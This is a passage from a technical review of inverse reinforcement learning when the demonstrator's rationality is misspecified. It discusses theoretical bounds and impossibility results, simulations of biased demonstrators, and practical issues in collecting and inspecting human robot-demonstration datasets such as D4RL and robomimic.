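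The bound can be too loose to be useful. In the near-and-far example with θ restricted to between 0 and 3, the condition holds with c of about 0.016, so 2/c is about 127. The short-sighted demonstrator's KL divergence from the assumed policy is 2.2, so the theorem limits the squared error to about 280. The actual squared error is 1.5, and the restriction on θ already keeps it to 4 or less. The curvature is so small because at θ = 3 the assumed demonstrator would almost always pick the far reward, and raising θ further would hardly change its choices. If θ had no upper limit, c would be zero and the theorem would not apply.

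For short-sightedness in particular, Hong and colleagues bound the KL divergence by

2|A|R|γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)),

where |A| is the number of actions, R the largest reward, and γ̃ and γ* the assumed and true discount rates. The bound shrinks in proportion to the gap between the discount rates, but the denominator makes it large when both are near 1. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount rates of 0.95 and 0.94, it comes to 13.

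### When log-concavity fails

Hong and colleagues give a counterexample on a 3-by-3 grid. From the centre, the value of moving up is the larger of θ and 10 − θ. Moving up is the best action when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not from 4 to 6. Log-concavity requires that once an action becomes less likely as θ rises, it does not become more likely again, so a near-optimal walker on this grid violates the condition.

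The same problem can arise whenever a demonstrator plans ahead. In a single choice between fixed prizes, each Q-value is a straight line in θ, so the logarithm of a Boltzmann probability cannot curve upwards. When later choices matter, each Q-value is the value of the best of several plans. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, each plan's value is a straight line in the weights, and the maximum of several straight lines curves upwards. This upward curve can outweigh the downward curve that the theorem needs.

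Strong log-concavity also excludes any two rewards that produce the same behaviour. If two parameter vectors gave identical policies in some state, every action would have to be more probable at the midpoint between them than at either end, and the probabilities would add up to more than 1. Potential shaping produces different rewards with the same behaviour in every world, so the condition can hold only for a family of rewards chosen to exclude such pairs. Hong and colleagues assume a unique best-fitting reward from the start, and say they regard the ambiguity of rewards as a separate question.

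Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to that separation. They point out that most real problems have no unique best-fitting reward, and that Hong and colleagues leave open whether log-concavity usually holds. They replace squared distance with a STARC distance, which is 0 when two rewards rank all policies the same way and is never more than 1.

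They first show that a behavioural model is robust to small changes in the observed policy exactly when rewards that are far apart always produce policies that are far apart. They then prove that no continuous model has this property, which rules out both the Boltzmann and the maximum-entropy model. For example, if a reward makes the demonstrator almost indifferent between all actions, reversing its sign barely changes the nearly random behaviour but reverses every ranking of policies. Fixing the overall size of the reward does not help, because potential shaping can make up the required size without affecting behaviour.

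This result is less alarming than it looks because STARC distances ignore scale. If the learner gets the sign of the reward wrong, the error counts as total even when the demonstrator hardly cares which action to take and little may be at stake. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their distances are demanding and that weaker guarantees may be possible with other distances.

Their results on discount rates and transition probabilities answer the question they left open in 2022. If the learner's discount rate differs at all from the demonstrator's, the STARC distance between the inferred and true rewards is not guaranteed to stay below any limit smaller than 0.5. Potential shaping is again the reason. Adding shaping terms of the form 0.951·Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward does not change the behaviour of a demonstrator who discounts at 0.951. For a learner who assumes 0.95, each of these terms leaves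 a remainder of 0.001·Φ(s′). With potentials around 1,000, the remainder is as large as the near reward in the example. Potentials can be arbitrarily large, so the remainder can outweigh the rest of the reward however close the two discount rates are. A slightly wrong belief about how often steps slip has the same effect, through the way reward is split between landing squares.

Rewards with enormous hidden potentials may be rare, and excluding them can make the method less sensitive to a wrong discount rate. In the near-and-far example, only θ is unknown, and its estimate is 1.91 when the demonstrator's discount rate is 0.94 and 1.59 when it is 0.90. The order reverses only when the discount rate falls below about 0.84. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards could avoid some of their negative results, provided the true reward stays among those allowed. An experimenter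 who wrote the reward can ensure that it does, but someone studying people has to guess which rewards to allow.

The encouraging theorem and the negative results are compatible. Hong and colleagues bound the average error within a family of rewards where different rewards produce clearly different behaviour, while Skalse and Abate ask for a guarantee that covers all rewards, including pairs that behaviour hardly distinguishes. Hong and colleagues also report that inferred rewards improved as the assumed model came closer to the demonstrator, in tests with simulated biases and with human data. But they warn that anyone who relies on their bound where log-concavity fails could unknowingly get a catastrophically bad reward.

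### Why the data cannot supply the missing assumption

One way to avoid misspecification would be to learn both the reward and the demonstrator's way of planning from the same behaviour. In the near-and-far example, the short-sighted demonstrator with θ = 2 and the matched demonstrator with θ = 0.76 make identical choices when the far reward is 5 steps away. When it is 2 steps away, the short-sighted demonstrator picks it 80% of the time and the matched one 21%. An observer could use this difference to tell them apart, but only because it considers two planners and assumes that each behaves consistently across distances.

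Without such restrictions, any reward fits any behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* for a planner p, a function that takes a reward R and returns a policy. For every policy π and every reward R, there is a p with p(R) = π, because p can simply return π whatever reward it receives. They add, from earlier work by Everitt and colleagues, that whatever policy an agent follows without knowing which reward is correct, some possible reward makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

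Armstrong and Mindermann show that the usual remedy for absurd-seeming explanations, preferring simpler ones, does not rule out a planner that ignores its reward. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the planner and the reward. Any such program can output the policy with one short extra step, applying the planner to the reward. Another short step turns the policy into a planner that always returns it, paired with a reward of zero everywhere. The program for this empty explanation is therefore hardly longer than the shortest program for any explanation. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner minimise instead of maximise also adds almost nothing to the program, so a preference for simplicity can't distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

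The argument requires a programming language in which these steps are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible account of a person is much longer than the empty one, and they support this with examples. For instance, an accurate account of human bias would have to specify why irrelevant numbers seem to sway the price people will pay for chocolate more than for wine.

Observing the demonstrator in more situations doesn't solve the problem either, because a minimiser of the negative reward behaves the same as a maximiser of the reward in every world. The observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, or judgements about what counts as a reasonable goal or a mistake. Behaviour alone can't provide these. For example, a discount rate of 0.7 might be an error that the demonstrator would regret, or a sincere preference for having things soon.

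Shah and colleagues looked for the weakest assumptions that would avoid the impossibility. They assumed that the demonstrator plans the same way in similar environments, but this alone still allows the minimiser. They therefore also assumed either that the demonstrator is close to optimal or that the observer already knows the demonstrator's reward in some tasks. Hong and colleagues cite work by Chan and colleagues in which correctly knowing the demonstrator's type of irrationality led to better reward inference than observing an optimal expert.

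## Simulating biased demonstrators

To test whether a biased demonstrator reveals more about its reward than an optimal one, a researcher has to know both the bias and the reward. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) say in *Human irrationality* that ideally they would have recruited people, and explain why they simulated them instead. An experimenter can't assign a bias to a person, and people have a mixture of biases, some of them still undiscovered. Asking people what they want is not a reliable way to learn their reward, because a bias may affect their answers too, and an experimenter who misunderstood that bias would never notice the mistake.

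### Changing one part of the planner

The usual starting point is value iteration, whose two steps combine into the Bellman update:

V(s) ← max over a of Σ P(s′|s,a) [r(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)].

Chan and colleagues distorted one part of this update at a time. Each distortion has a parameter that sets its strength.

| Bias | Part of the update that changes | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sightedness (discounting) | γ | A smaller γ |
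| Short-sightedness (horizon) | Number of updates | Stop after h updates |
| Hyperbolic discounting | r + γV | (r + V) / (1 + kV) |
| Illusion of control | P | Pⁿ, rescaled to add up to 1 |
| Optimism | P | P · exp(ω(r + γV)), rescaled to add up to 1 |
| Loss aversion | r | log(1 + r) for a gain; −c · log(1 + x) for a loss of size x |
| Extremal bias | r + γV | The larger of r and (1 − α)r + αV |
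| Boltzmann noise | max | An average of the Q-values, weighted by exp(βQ) |

Suppose a step goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and slips to either side 10% of the time. With n = 2, the planner assumes a 97% chance of success. With n = 0.1, it assumes 38%, so it acts almost as if its choice of direction didn't matter. An optimist with ω = 3.16, facing even odds of winning 1 or nothing, plans as if it had a 96% chance of winning. A loss-averse agent with c = 2 needs a gain of 3 to make up for a loss of 1. An agent with extremal bias cares more about the best moment of an episode than about the total.

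Hyperbolic discounting shows how much the choice of formula matters. Its best-known effect is a reversal of preferences. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of a person who takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. Dividing each amount by 1 + d, where d is the delay in days, reproduces this reversal. The $100 now is worth 100 and the $110 tomorrow is worth 55, while the $100 in 30 days is worth 3.23 and the $110 in 31 days is worth 3.44.

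The update in the table produces hyperbolic discounting, but it does not make preferences reverse as the date approaches. Under that update, a reward r that arrives after d steps, with no rewards in between, is worth r/(1 + kdr). The reciprocal of this value is 1/r + kd, so postponing both options by 30 days adds 30k to both reciprocals and can't change their order. With k = 0.001, for example, the agent prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow (100 against 99.1) and still prefers the $100 when both are 30 days further away (25.0 against 24.9).

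To get the reversal, the planner has to keep track of the delay as well as the state. Evans and colleagues therefore compute

EU(s, a, d) = r(s,a)/(1 + kd) + the expected value of EU(s′, a′, d + 1),

where a′ is the action that the agent expects to take next. A naive agent expects its future self to weigh rewards as it does now, from a distance. A sophisticated agent expects its future self to start again from a delay of zero, which is what will happen.

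*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives an example in which buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefit one step later has a reward of 30. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so a naive agent buys the membership. At the gym, the remaining plan is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the agent goes home. A sophisticated agent foresees this and does not buy the membership. The two agents behave differently from the first step, even though they have the same reward and discount function.

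A learner that allows for time-inconsistent demonstrators can reach the opposite conclusion from one that doesn't. Evans and colleagues considered a person who went to a donut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. Their model, which included temptation, gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café. A model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and treated one of the three trips as noise.

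### When a known bias helps the learner

Chan and colleagues generated 20 random worlds with 10 states and 2 actions. Each action in each state could lead to two next states, with random probabilities. Three states carried a reward, and each reward could take four values, giving 4³ = 64 candidate reward functions. The discount rate was 0.99. A simulated demonstrator took 3, 15 or 30 steps from each of the seven states without a reward, ten times from each.

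The learner had a correct model of the demonstrator's bias, including its strength. It calculated the exact posterior probability of each candidate reward by Bayes' rule, so optimisation error could not explain a poor result. Chan and colleagues scored it by log loss, the average of −log P(true reward | walk). A perfect learner scores 0. If all 64 candidates start out equally likely, a learner that ignores the walk scores log 64, or 4.16.

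Given enough data, every type of bias except loss aversion had at least one setting at which the learner did better than with a rational demonstrator. With 30 steps, optimism with ω = 3.16 gave the best result, followed by n = 0.1 and Boltzmann noise with β = 10. Setting n = 0.1 makes the planner underestimate how much its actions matter, which is the reverse of an illusion of control.

The statistical test behind this result compared the best setting of each type. With 89,600 simulated walks per type, even a tiny difference would be statistically significant, so the p-values (below 0.001) indicate little about the size of the effect. A real person's optimism also may not be at the most informative level.

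This happens because a rational agent often does the same thing under many different rewards. Chan and colleagues illustrate this on an icy 5-by-5 grid with a hole and two reward squares. A rational walker detours round the hole to reach the larger reward, worth 4, whether the smaller one is worth 1 or nothing. A walker that plans only five steps ahead goes to the smaller reward only if it is worth 1. The short-sighted walker collects less, but an observer can learn the value of the smaller square from its route. Loss aversion may have failed to help because it only rescales the rewards. The agent still plans optimally for the rescaled rewards, so its behaviour need not be any more varied.

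They also proved that the advantage can be arbitrarily large. Suppose one action earns θ, a positive whole number, and the other earns 0. A rational agent always takes the first action, so an observer learns nothing about θ from its choices. A Boltzmann-rational agent takes it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βθ)), which is different for every θ. The proof assumes that the observer knows this probability exactly. With β = 1, the agent picks the worse action about once in 8,100 choices when θ is 9 and once in 22,000 when θ is 10, so a real observer would need tens of thousands of choices to tell the two values apart.

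For a more realistic test, Chan and colleagues simulated a car merging into a lane between two other cars. The driver planned 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead, and the learner knew which. One method computed a posterior over four candidate rewards, which they scored by log loss; ignoring the data gives a loss of log 4, or 1.39. Another method searched for a single best-fitting reward. They scored that reward by the cosine similarity between its weights and the true ones (1 if they point in the same direction) and by the return of a car that optimised it (1 for optimal driving, 0 for driving straight on at constant speed).

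| Driver's planning horizon | Log loss | Cosine similarity | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 steps | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 steps | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

The driver with the longest horizon merged in much the same way under all four rewards, so the learner could infer almost nothing about which reward it had. Drivers with shorter horizons sometimes left the road to overtake if their reward put enough weight on speed, and the learner could use only whether they overtook to infer the reward. If two of the four rewards lead to overtaking, the best possible log loss is log 2, or 0.693. If the split is three to one, it is 0.824. The measured values match these almost exactly.

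The 3-step driver's reward was the most similar to the true one, but the 5-step driver's reward led to driving that earned more. Chan and colleagues also gave the search for a single reward a considerable advantage by starting it from the true weights to keep it from getting stuck.

Knowing a demonstrator's bias isn't always enough to recover the reward. Skalse and Abate proved that for agents with hyperbolic or other non-exponential discounting, IRL generally cannot infer enough about the reward to identify the correct optimal policy, even with unlimited data. Their proof concerns agents that can change their minds, and it allows any reward function, whereas Chan and colleagues' learner chose among 64.

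### When the learner has the wrong bias

Chan and colleagues then had the learner assume Boltzmann noise with β = 10, whatever the demonstrator's actual bias. This harmed inference far more than any differences between the biases did. In some cases the learner did worse than if it had kept its prior. In the random worlds, that means a log loss above 4.16, so the true reward typically ended up with a probability below 1 in 64. The wrong model also seriously harmed inference in the driving task.

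On the icy grid, for example, a walker that plans at most four steps ahead doesn't consider the reward at the top and heads for the one at the bottom. A learner that assumes Boltzmann noise infers that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one. If the top one is in fact much larger, the learner rules out the true reward. Log loss penalizes such confident errors heavily and without upper limit, but it doesn't measure how much worse someone would do by acting on the inferred reward.

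*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) proved that when a demonstrator makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward shrinks exponentially as the learner's assumed β grows. If a mistake lowers the demonstrator's reward by 1, a learner with β = 1 gives that choice a probability of at most 37% under the true reward, and a learner with β = 10 gives it at most 1 in 22,000. A few such mistakes are enough to make the learner rule out the true reward. The paper therefore recommends erring on the low side when β is uncertain.

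They also tested whether a well-chosen β could replace a model of the bias. Their simulated demonstrators chose with Boltzmann noise (β = 1), using values distorted by short-sightedness, extremal bias or optimism. The learner first estimated β from demonstrations for four known rewards, then inferred an unknown reward from five more demonstrations. They measured regret, the ground-truth reward lost by optimising the inferred reward instead of the true one.

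Compared with assuming β = 1, fitting β reduced regret for short-sightedness and extremal bias but not for optimism. A learner with the correct model of the bias often did much better than either. The Boltzmann model failed for the strongest optimists because no candidate reward made it fit their behaviour, and for an extremely short-sighted demonstrator (γ = 0.1) because all the candidate rewards fitted the behaviour about equally well.

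A roughly correct model of the bias seems to be more useful. Chan and colleagues found that a learner with the right type of bias but the wrong strength often still beat one that assumed Boltzmann noise. Confusing the two forms of short-sightedness, a low discount rate and a limited horizon, was also better than ignoring short-sightedness altogether. However, they compared these learners only with a Boltzmann model fixed at β = 10, and some of the advantage might disappear with a lower or fitted β. They also say that a learner still needs a precise model of the bias to exploit the extra information in biased behaviour.

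### Learning the bias from demonstrations

Shah and colleagues tested whether a learner could infer the bias on its own. They used twelve synthetic demonstrators on their 14-by-14 grids. Six had no noise: an optimal agent, a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted agent, and an overconfident and an underconfident agent, which both misjudged the chance of slipping. The overconfident agent walked close to squares with a negative reward, while the underconfident one made long detours to avoid them. The other six were the same agents with Boltzmann noise added to their choices.

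The learner modelled the demonstrator's planning with a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers approximate rounds of value iteration. Since a step on the grid reaches only adjacent squares, a small filter applied to every square can calculate Q from the neighbouring values, and the next layer takes the maximum. The filter's weights are learned, so training can fit the planning to the demonstrator's behaviour. Because the whole network is differentiable, gradient descent can adjust either the planner or the reward until the network's actions match the demonstrator's.

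Shah and colleagues had one algorithm for each of the two assumptions that they used to get round Armstrong and Mindermann's result:

- With some rewards known, the algorithm trains the planner on 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards, freezes it, and infers the rewards for another 1,000.
- With a demonstrator assumed to be close to optimal, the algorithm first trains the planner to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusts planner and rewards together on 8,000 demonstrations with unknown rewards.

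For comparison, they trained the same network to imitate an optimal or a Boltzmann-rational agent and kept it fixed while inferring the rewards. This isolates the effect of learning the bias, because using a network handicaps all four versions equally. They also inferred rewards with soft value iteration, an exact planner, assuming a nearly optimal demonstrator.

The table shows how much of the maximum reward a walker earned by planning on the inferred reward. The last column gives Shah and colleagues' averages, and the other two give separate averages of their results for noise-free and noisy demonstrators.

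| Planner used for inference | Noise-free (%) | Noisy (%) | All twelve (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimality | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann noise | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Network, learned with some known rewards | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Network, learned from a near-optimal start | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Exact planner, assumes near-optimality | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

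On average, learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions, but without known rewards it was only about one point better than whichever assumption suited the demonstrator. The main benefit of learning the planner without known rewards was that nobody had to say in advance whether the demonstrator was noisy. Known rewards made a large difference for the noisy hyperbolic discounters. With these demonstrators, the learned planner earned 98.5% and 98.8%, compared with 77.3% and 74.5% for the network that assumed Boltzmann noise.

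For the noise-free demonstrators, the exact planner did best in every case, although it ignored their biases. With the overconfident agent it earned 97.5%, while the two learned planners earned 82.1% and 86.7%. The optimal agent gives the cleanest estimate of how much reward is lost by using a network instead of the exact planner, since it has no bias to learn. With this agent, the exact planner earned 98.1% and the planner learned with known rewards earned 86.9%. Without known rewards, the learned planner earned 86.2% when training alternated between planner and reward, and 88.5% when it adjusted both at once.

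Replacing the exact planner with a network reduced performance by about 10 points, and learning the bias recovered less than one. Shah and colleagues therefore conclude that the loss from approximation outweighs the benefit of learning the bias. Part of the loss probably arose because the network ran only 10 rounds of value iteration. Each round carries information about a reward roughly one square further, and on a 14-by-14 grid with walls the best square can be much more than 10 squares away.

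The conclusion doesn't hold for the noisy demonstrators, where the exact planner did much worse than the learned ones because it treated random slips as deliberate choices. An exact planner that allowed for the noise might have done better again, but Shah and colleagues don't report testing one. Chan and colleagues' experiments, which use exact inference and the correct bias, give a better idea of what a learner could gain if the approximation problem were solved.

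### From programmed biases to people

Chan and colleagues changed only the planner and kept the worlds, candidate rewards and inference the same, so any difference in log loss must come from the planner. But the results are about a formula that the experimenter chose. A method that handles their version of hyperbolic discounting has still not been tested on a person who plans to exercise and then changes their mind. Some errors also don't correspond to a changed term in the planner's update. For example, *More Than Irrational* (2025) simulates agents that act irrationally because they remember the past imperfectly, and says that even this memory model is probably too simple for realistically sophisticated agents.

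A programmed bias is also the same in every task, whereas Shah and colleagues think people probably have different biases in different tasks. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) deals with learning from people's judgements rather than from demonstrations. It cites Chan and colleagues' finding but argues against adjusting β for a whole situation, because lowering β wherever a bias is likely also gives less weight to the people who avoided it.

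Mixed biases cause a further problem that experiments with one bias at a time can't reveal. Suppose a demonstrator's optimism raises the perceived chance of winning a distant prize from 50% to 75%, while short-sightedness cuts the prize's perceived value by a third. The biases cancel, since 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.5, and the demonstrator chooses as a rational agent would. A learner that assumes no bias therefore infers the prize's true value, while one that correctly allows for the optimism but not the short-sightedness infers a value one third too low. Chan and colleagues' encouraging result about roughly correct models may therefore not extend to people, whose biases an experimenter can measure only in part.

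## Collecting and inspecting human demonstrations

People bring habits to a demonstration that the experimenter did not ask for. *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning* (Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2022) describes two people using a simulated robot arm to pick up a nut. One moved across the table and then down, while the other moved down first and then across. Either way works, and people choose between them without thinking. But a learner trained on both may learn a movement that fails, and an IRL method may treat the habit as something the person wanted. Researchers can prevent some of these problems while recording but have to look for the rest afterwards.

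### Running the sessions

The first task is to tell people the objective. If the instruction is only to "place the square nut on the square peg", each operator (the person controlling the robot) chooses how to do it. Showing everyone an example makes the demonstrations more alike but less informative about what people do unprompted. Gandhi and colleagues cite a study by Gopalan and colleagues in which only a third of demonstrators gave compatible demonstrations when they had seen no videos or specific subtasks.

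The input device limits which actions people can take. A keyboard allows only a few directions, so a diagonal movement becomes a series of horizontal and vertical moves. A smartphone or a SpaceMouse, a knob that the operator pushes and twists, allows smoother movement but also records hand tremor. Controlling a robot through such a device, called teleoperation, can also add a delay. If an operator reacts to a picture that is 0.2 seconds old and the system records 20 actions per second, each action responds to the state four steps earlier. A learner that pairs each action with the current state will then use the wrong state.

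If participants don't practice first, their early recordings show them learning the controls as well as doing the task. Gandhi and colleagues gave their participants three practice episodes. Whether three is enough depends on the device, and a researcher can check by numbering the episodes and seeing whether the later ones are still getting shorter.

All operators should get the same list of start states. Otherwise, a difference between two people may only reflect where the objects started. Each person should also repeat some of the starts to show how much their demonstrations vary from the same start.

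A tight time limit makes people hurry and causes slow successes to be labelled as failures. If an episode continues after the task is complete, the recording ends with idle steps that a learner may imitate. The file should therefore note whether each episode ended in success, in failure, at the time limit or because the person gave up.

Demonstrations from one operator are consistent but describe only that person. Drawing conclusions about people in general requires several operators and a record of who produced each episode. Studies should also keep failed attempts. Gandhi and colleagues asked some participants for ten successful demonstrations, so someone who succeeded half the time would have made about twenty attempts and contributed only the ten successes. Discarding failures can also distort an inferred reward, as in the earlier example of the gamble.

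### An instructed score is only roughly what people pursue

Experimenters can't observe a person's reward directly, but they can give the person a score to maximise. For example, a participant delivering a cup might get 10 points for the delivery, minus 1 for every second it takes. The experimenter can calculate this score for any episode and use it in place of the ground-truth reward.

The participant may have goals that the score leaves out. Suppose a direct route takes 4 seconds and earns 6 points, while a more careful route takes 6 seconds and earns 4. Someone who hates spilling things may still take the careful route. A method that infers a penalty for spills describes this person correctly, but it looks wrong when the experimenter compares the inferred reward with the instructed score.

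People may also stop early. Someone who gets a point for each of ten objects they sort might sort six and decide that this is enough. A method that assumes near-optimal behaviour would then infer that the last four were worth less than the effort of sorting them. Others misunderstand the rule and assume, for example, that the clock starts when they pick up the cup.

Paying participants in proportion to their score and showing a running total on the screen should bring them closer to the instructed objective. To check for misunderstandings, the experimenter can show participants pairs of recorded episodes and ask which one scored higher. Someone who answers correctly and still takes the careful route has probably understood the scoring rule but not adopted the score as their objective. Chan and colleagues' objection to asking people what they want is weaker here because the question is about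 the rule rather than the person's wishes.

### What the public datasets contain

Adroit is a set of tasks in which a simulated robot hand with 24 degrees of freedom has to hammer in a nail, open a door, twirl a pen or move a ball. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, released 25 human trajectories for each task as part of a benchmark for offline reinforcement learning, where a program learns from fixed recordings that include rewards. They also released a large set from an RL-trained expert and a "cloned" set. To make the cloned set, they trained a policy to imitate the human demonstrations, ran it, and mixed its trajectories half and half with the originals. The cloned set is much larger than the human one but contains no additional human behaviour.

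The human data have a known problem with where episodes begin and end. TensorFlow's dataset catalogue lists 50 human episodes for version 0 of the door task and 25 for version 1, although the two files are almost the same size (3.36 and 3.42 MiB). For the hammer task, it lists 70 episodes in version 0, but the original paper reports 25.

A likely explanation is that the older files contain long recordings that were cut into pieces. The current version of the door data has 6,729 steps in 25 episodes, an average of 269 per episode, according to the Farama Foundation's *Human* page for that task. The door environment stops after 200 steps. If every recording lasted between 200 and 400 steps, a cut at step 200 would turn 25 recordings into 50 pieces. Some would end before the door was open, and others would begin partway through the task.

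The human data for the pen task had the opposite problem of being a single, very long trajectory, so Orsini and colleagues left them out. They used the human data for the door and hammer tasks, in version 0 of the environments. If their copy had the same cuts as TensorFlow's, some of their 11 human trajectories were fragments.

The current successor to D4RL is Minari, a library maintained by the Farama Foundation. Its pen data again have 25 episodes, averaging 200 steps, according to the Farama Foundation. On the door task, the 200-step limit still gives a learned policy less time than people took on average, so a fair test needs a longer limit. The Farama Foundation's *D4RL* page warns that not all of Minari's reproductions are identical to the original datasets. Both projects take their human demonstrations from the same repository, which D4RL's *Dataset Reproducibility Guide* names as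 its source. Minari is still under development, and the Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* list version 0.5.4 in September 2026, 17 months after the previous release. They also show that the door data changed names in 2024, so a paper that uses the data should give the full name and version.

The main dataset here for manipulation with a robot arm is robomimic. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues built it for *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021) to study how the source of the data affects learning. For most tasks, one experienced operator gave 200 demonstrations. Six other sets of 50 came from two experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced operators. The tasks range from lifting a cube to placing a nut on a rod and passing a hammer between two arms. The two-arm task needed two operators, so each of its sets of 50 came from a pair.

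Mandlekar and colleagues also made a dataset to test whether a method can tell good demonstrations from bad. An experienced operator demonstrated a task twice from each of 100 start states, once putting a can in the correct bin and once throwing it out of the robot's reach. The two demonstrations in each pair are similar until the robot grasps the can, so a method that uses rewards should be able to learn which ending to copy.

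Published accounts of robomimic differ on the input device. Mandlekar and colleagues report that the operators used smartphones and watched a video stream in a browser, up to several thousand miles from the simulation server. Gandhi and colleagues, who reused the nut data, say the device was a SpaceMouse. The difference matters when judging whether a jerk or a pause came from the operator or the connection.

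Public human datasets often include rewards, but the simulator calculates these from the recorded states, so they are not evidence of what the operators wanted. In robomimic, the reward is 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise, which is close to a natural instruction but ignores speed and care. Minari's door environment uses a dense reward, which gives the learner feedback throughout the episode. An example in Farama's release notes keeps only the door demonstrations with an average reward above 2 per step, which leaves 18 of 25. Without inspecting the other seven, a researcher can't tell whether the operators failed or just worked slowly.

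### Five features and how to test for them

Human demonstrations can differ from a matched synthetic expert's in several ways that need different remedies. The tests below use the repeated starts and operator labels from the collection procedure.

| Feature | What to compare | Sign that it is present |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | One person's repeats from the same start | Deviations scatter around one path, and their average shrinks towards zero with more repeats |
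| Several strategies | Paths from the same start | Separate clusters with few paths between them |
| Pauses and dependence on history | Predictions of the next action with and without the preceding states and actions | The history improves predictions on held-out episodes |
| Differences between operators | Predictions for new episodes by familiar operators and by operators left out of training | Predictions are worse for the operators left out |
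| Systematic bias | Choices in situations where the instructed score has a known best action | The same wrong action is the most frequent one, however many choices people make |

Several strategies can ruin behavioural cloning even if every demonstration is perfect. Suppose a small robot drives towards a post that is 1 metre wide. Half the demonstrators pass 1 metre to the left of its centre (position −1) and half pass 1 metre to the right (position +1). A network that minimises squared error looks for the position x with the smallest value of

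½(x + 1)² + ½(x − 1)² = x² + 1.

The network predicts x = 0, the centre of the post, so the robot crashes although no demonstrator did. More demonstrations of the same kind don't help. If a share p of the demonstrators goes right, the network predicts x = 2p − 1. The post extends half a metre to each side, so even a very thin robot clears it only if more than 75% of the demonstrators choose the same side.

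A policy that can represent two separate peaks avoids this average. IRL may avoid it too, because a reward that penalises collisions makes both routes equally good, but this depends on the features. If the only feature is the robot's sideways position when it reaches the post, the demonstrators' average position is zero, and driving straight into the post matches it exactly.

Pauses cause a different problem. Suppose an operator stops with the gripper above a nut, waits for nine steps to check the alignment, and lowers it on the tenth. The recorded state is the same for all ten steps, so a learner that uses only the current state gets nine examples of waiting and one of lowering. If it always picks the most frequent action, it waits forever. If it samples from the observed frequencies, it waits for nine steps on average, but lowers the gripper at once in 10% of cases and waits for at least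 20 steps in 12%. A learner that assumes Boltzmann-rational choice with β = 1 would infer that the value of waiting is log 9, or about 2.2, higher than the value of lowering.

No policy based on the current state alone can reproduce this operator. When Fu, Nachum and colleagues generated data with a partially trained agent, they made sure that the learner's model could represent the agent's policy, but they warn that human behaviour may fall outside the model. Some programs also depend on history, such as the controller that produced the same group's maze data, which records the waypoints it has reached. These data can be used to check the history test, which should give a positive result on them and a negative one on data from a policy that uses only the current state.

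One feature can also be mistaken for another. The last few steps may improve a prediction because the operator remembers something, or because those steps reveal who the operator is or which route they chose. The history test should therefore use one operator and one route at a time. Differences between operators may also reflect skill. In robomimic's can task, the experienced operators in the six-person group averaged 143 steps, while the inexperienced ones averaged 304.

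Systematic bias is the hardest feature of human demonstrations to establish. Ordinary recordings rarely contain situations where the best action is obvious, so the experimenter has to create some, for example by offering choices between near and far rewards at several distances. Even then, Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that behaviour alone can't show whether a person who consistently departs from the score they were told to pursue is making a mistake or following a goal of their own.

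### When operators conflict

Gandhi and colleagues measured how well a new operator's demonstrations fit with existing ones. They trained five networks by behavioural cloning on the demonstrations of one proficient operator. For each new state s and action a, they calculated a compatibility score

M = 1 − min((π(s) − a)²/λ, 1)

if the five networks roughly agreed about what to do in s, and set M = 1 if they did not. Here π(s) is the action that the networks predict and λ is a threshold of about 0.4. A squared difference of 0.1 gives a score of 0.75, and one of 0.4 or more gives 0. The measure penalises unexpected actions only in familiar states, since new states are where a learner most needs new data.

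They then added demonstrations from one operator at a time and retrained the policy, both with and without removing the incompatible parts. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the policy completed the task, first without and then with this filter. They trained the policy by imitation, without inferring a reward.

| Training data | Square nut | Round nut | Hammer in drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
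| Original operator only | 38.7 | 13.3 | 24.7 |
| Plus operator 1 | 54.3; 61.0 | 26.7; 32.0 | 38.0; 39.7 |
| Plus operator 2 | 40.3; 42.0 | 22.0; 26.7 | 33.3; 32.7 |
| Plus operator 3 | 37.3; 42.7 | 17.3; 18.0 | 8.0; 12.0 |
| Plus operator 4 | 27.3; 37.3 | 7.3; 13.3 | 4.0; 4.0 |

On the two nut tasks, extra demonstrations helped most when they came from operator 1, the original operator for those tasks. On the hammer task, adding five demonstrations from operator 4 to the original 25 cut the success rate from 24.7% to 4.0%. Filtering usually helped, but the claim that it leaves the policy at least as good as before does not hold for operators 3 and 4 on this task. A network that could represent two strategies did not solve the problem either and usually performed worse than the simpler networks.

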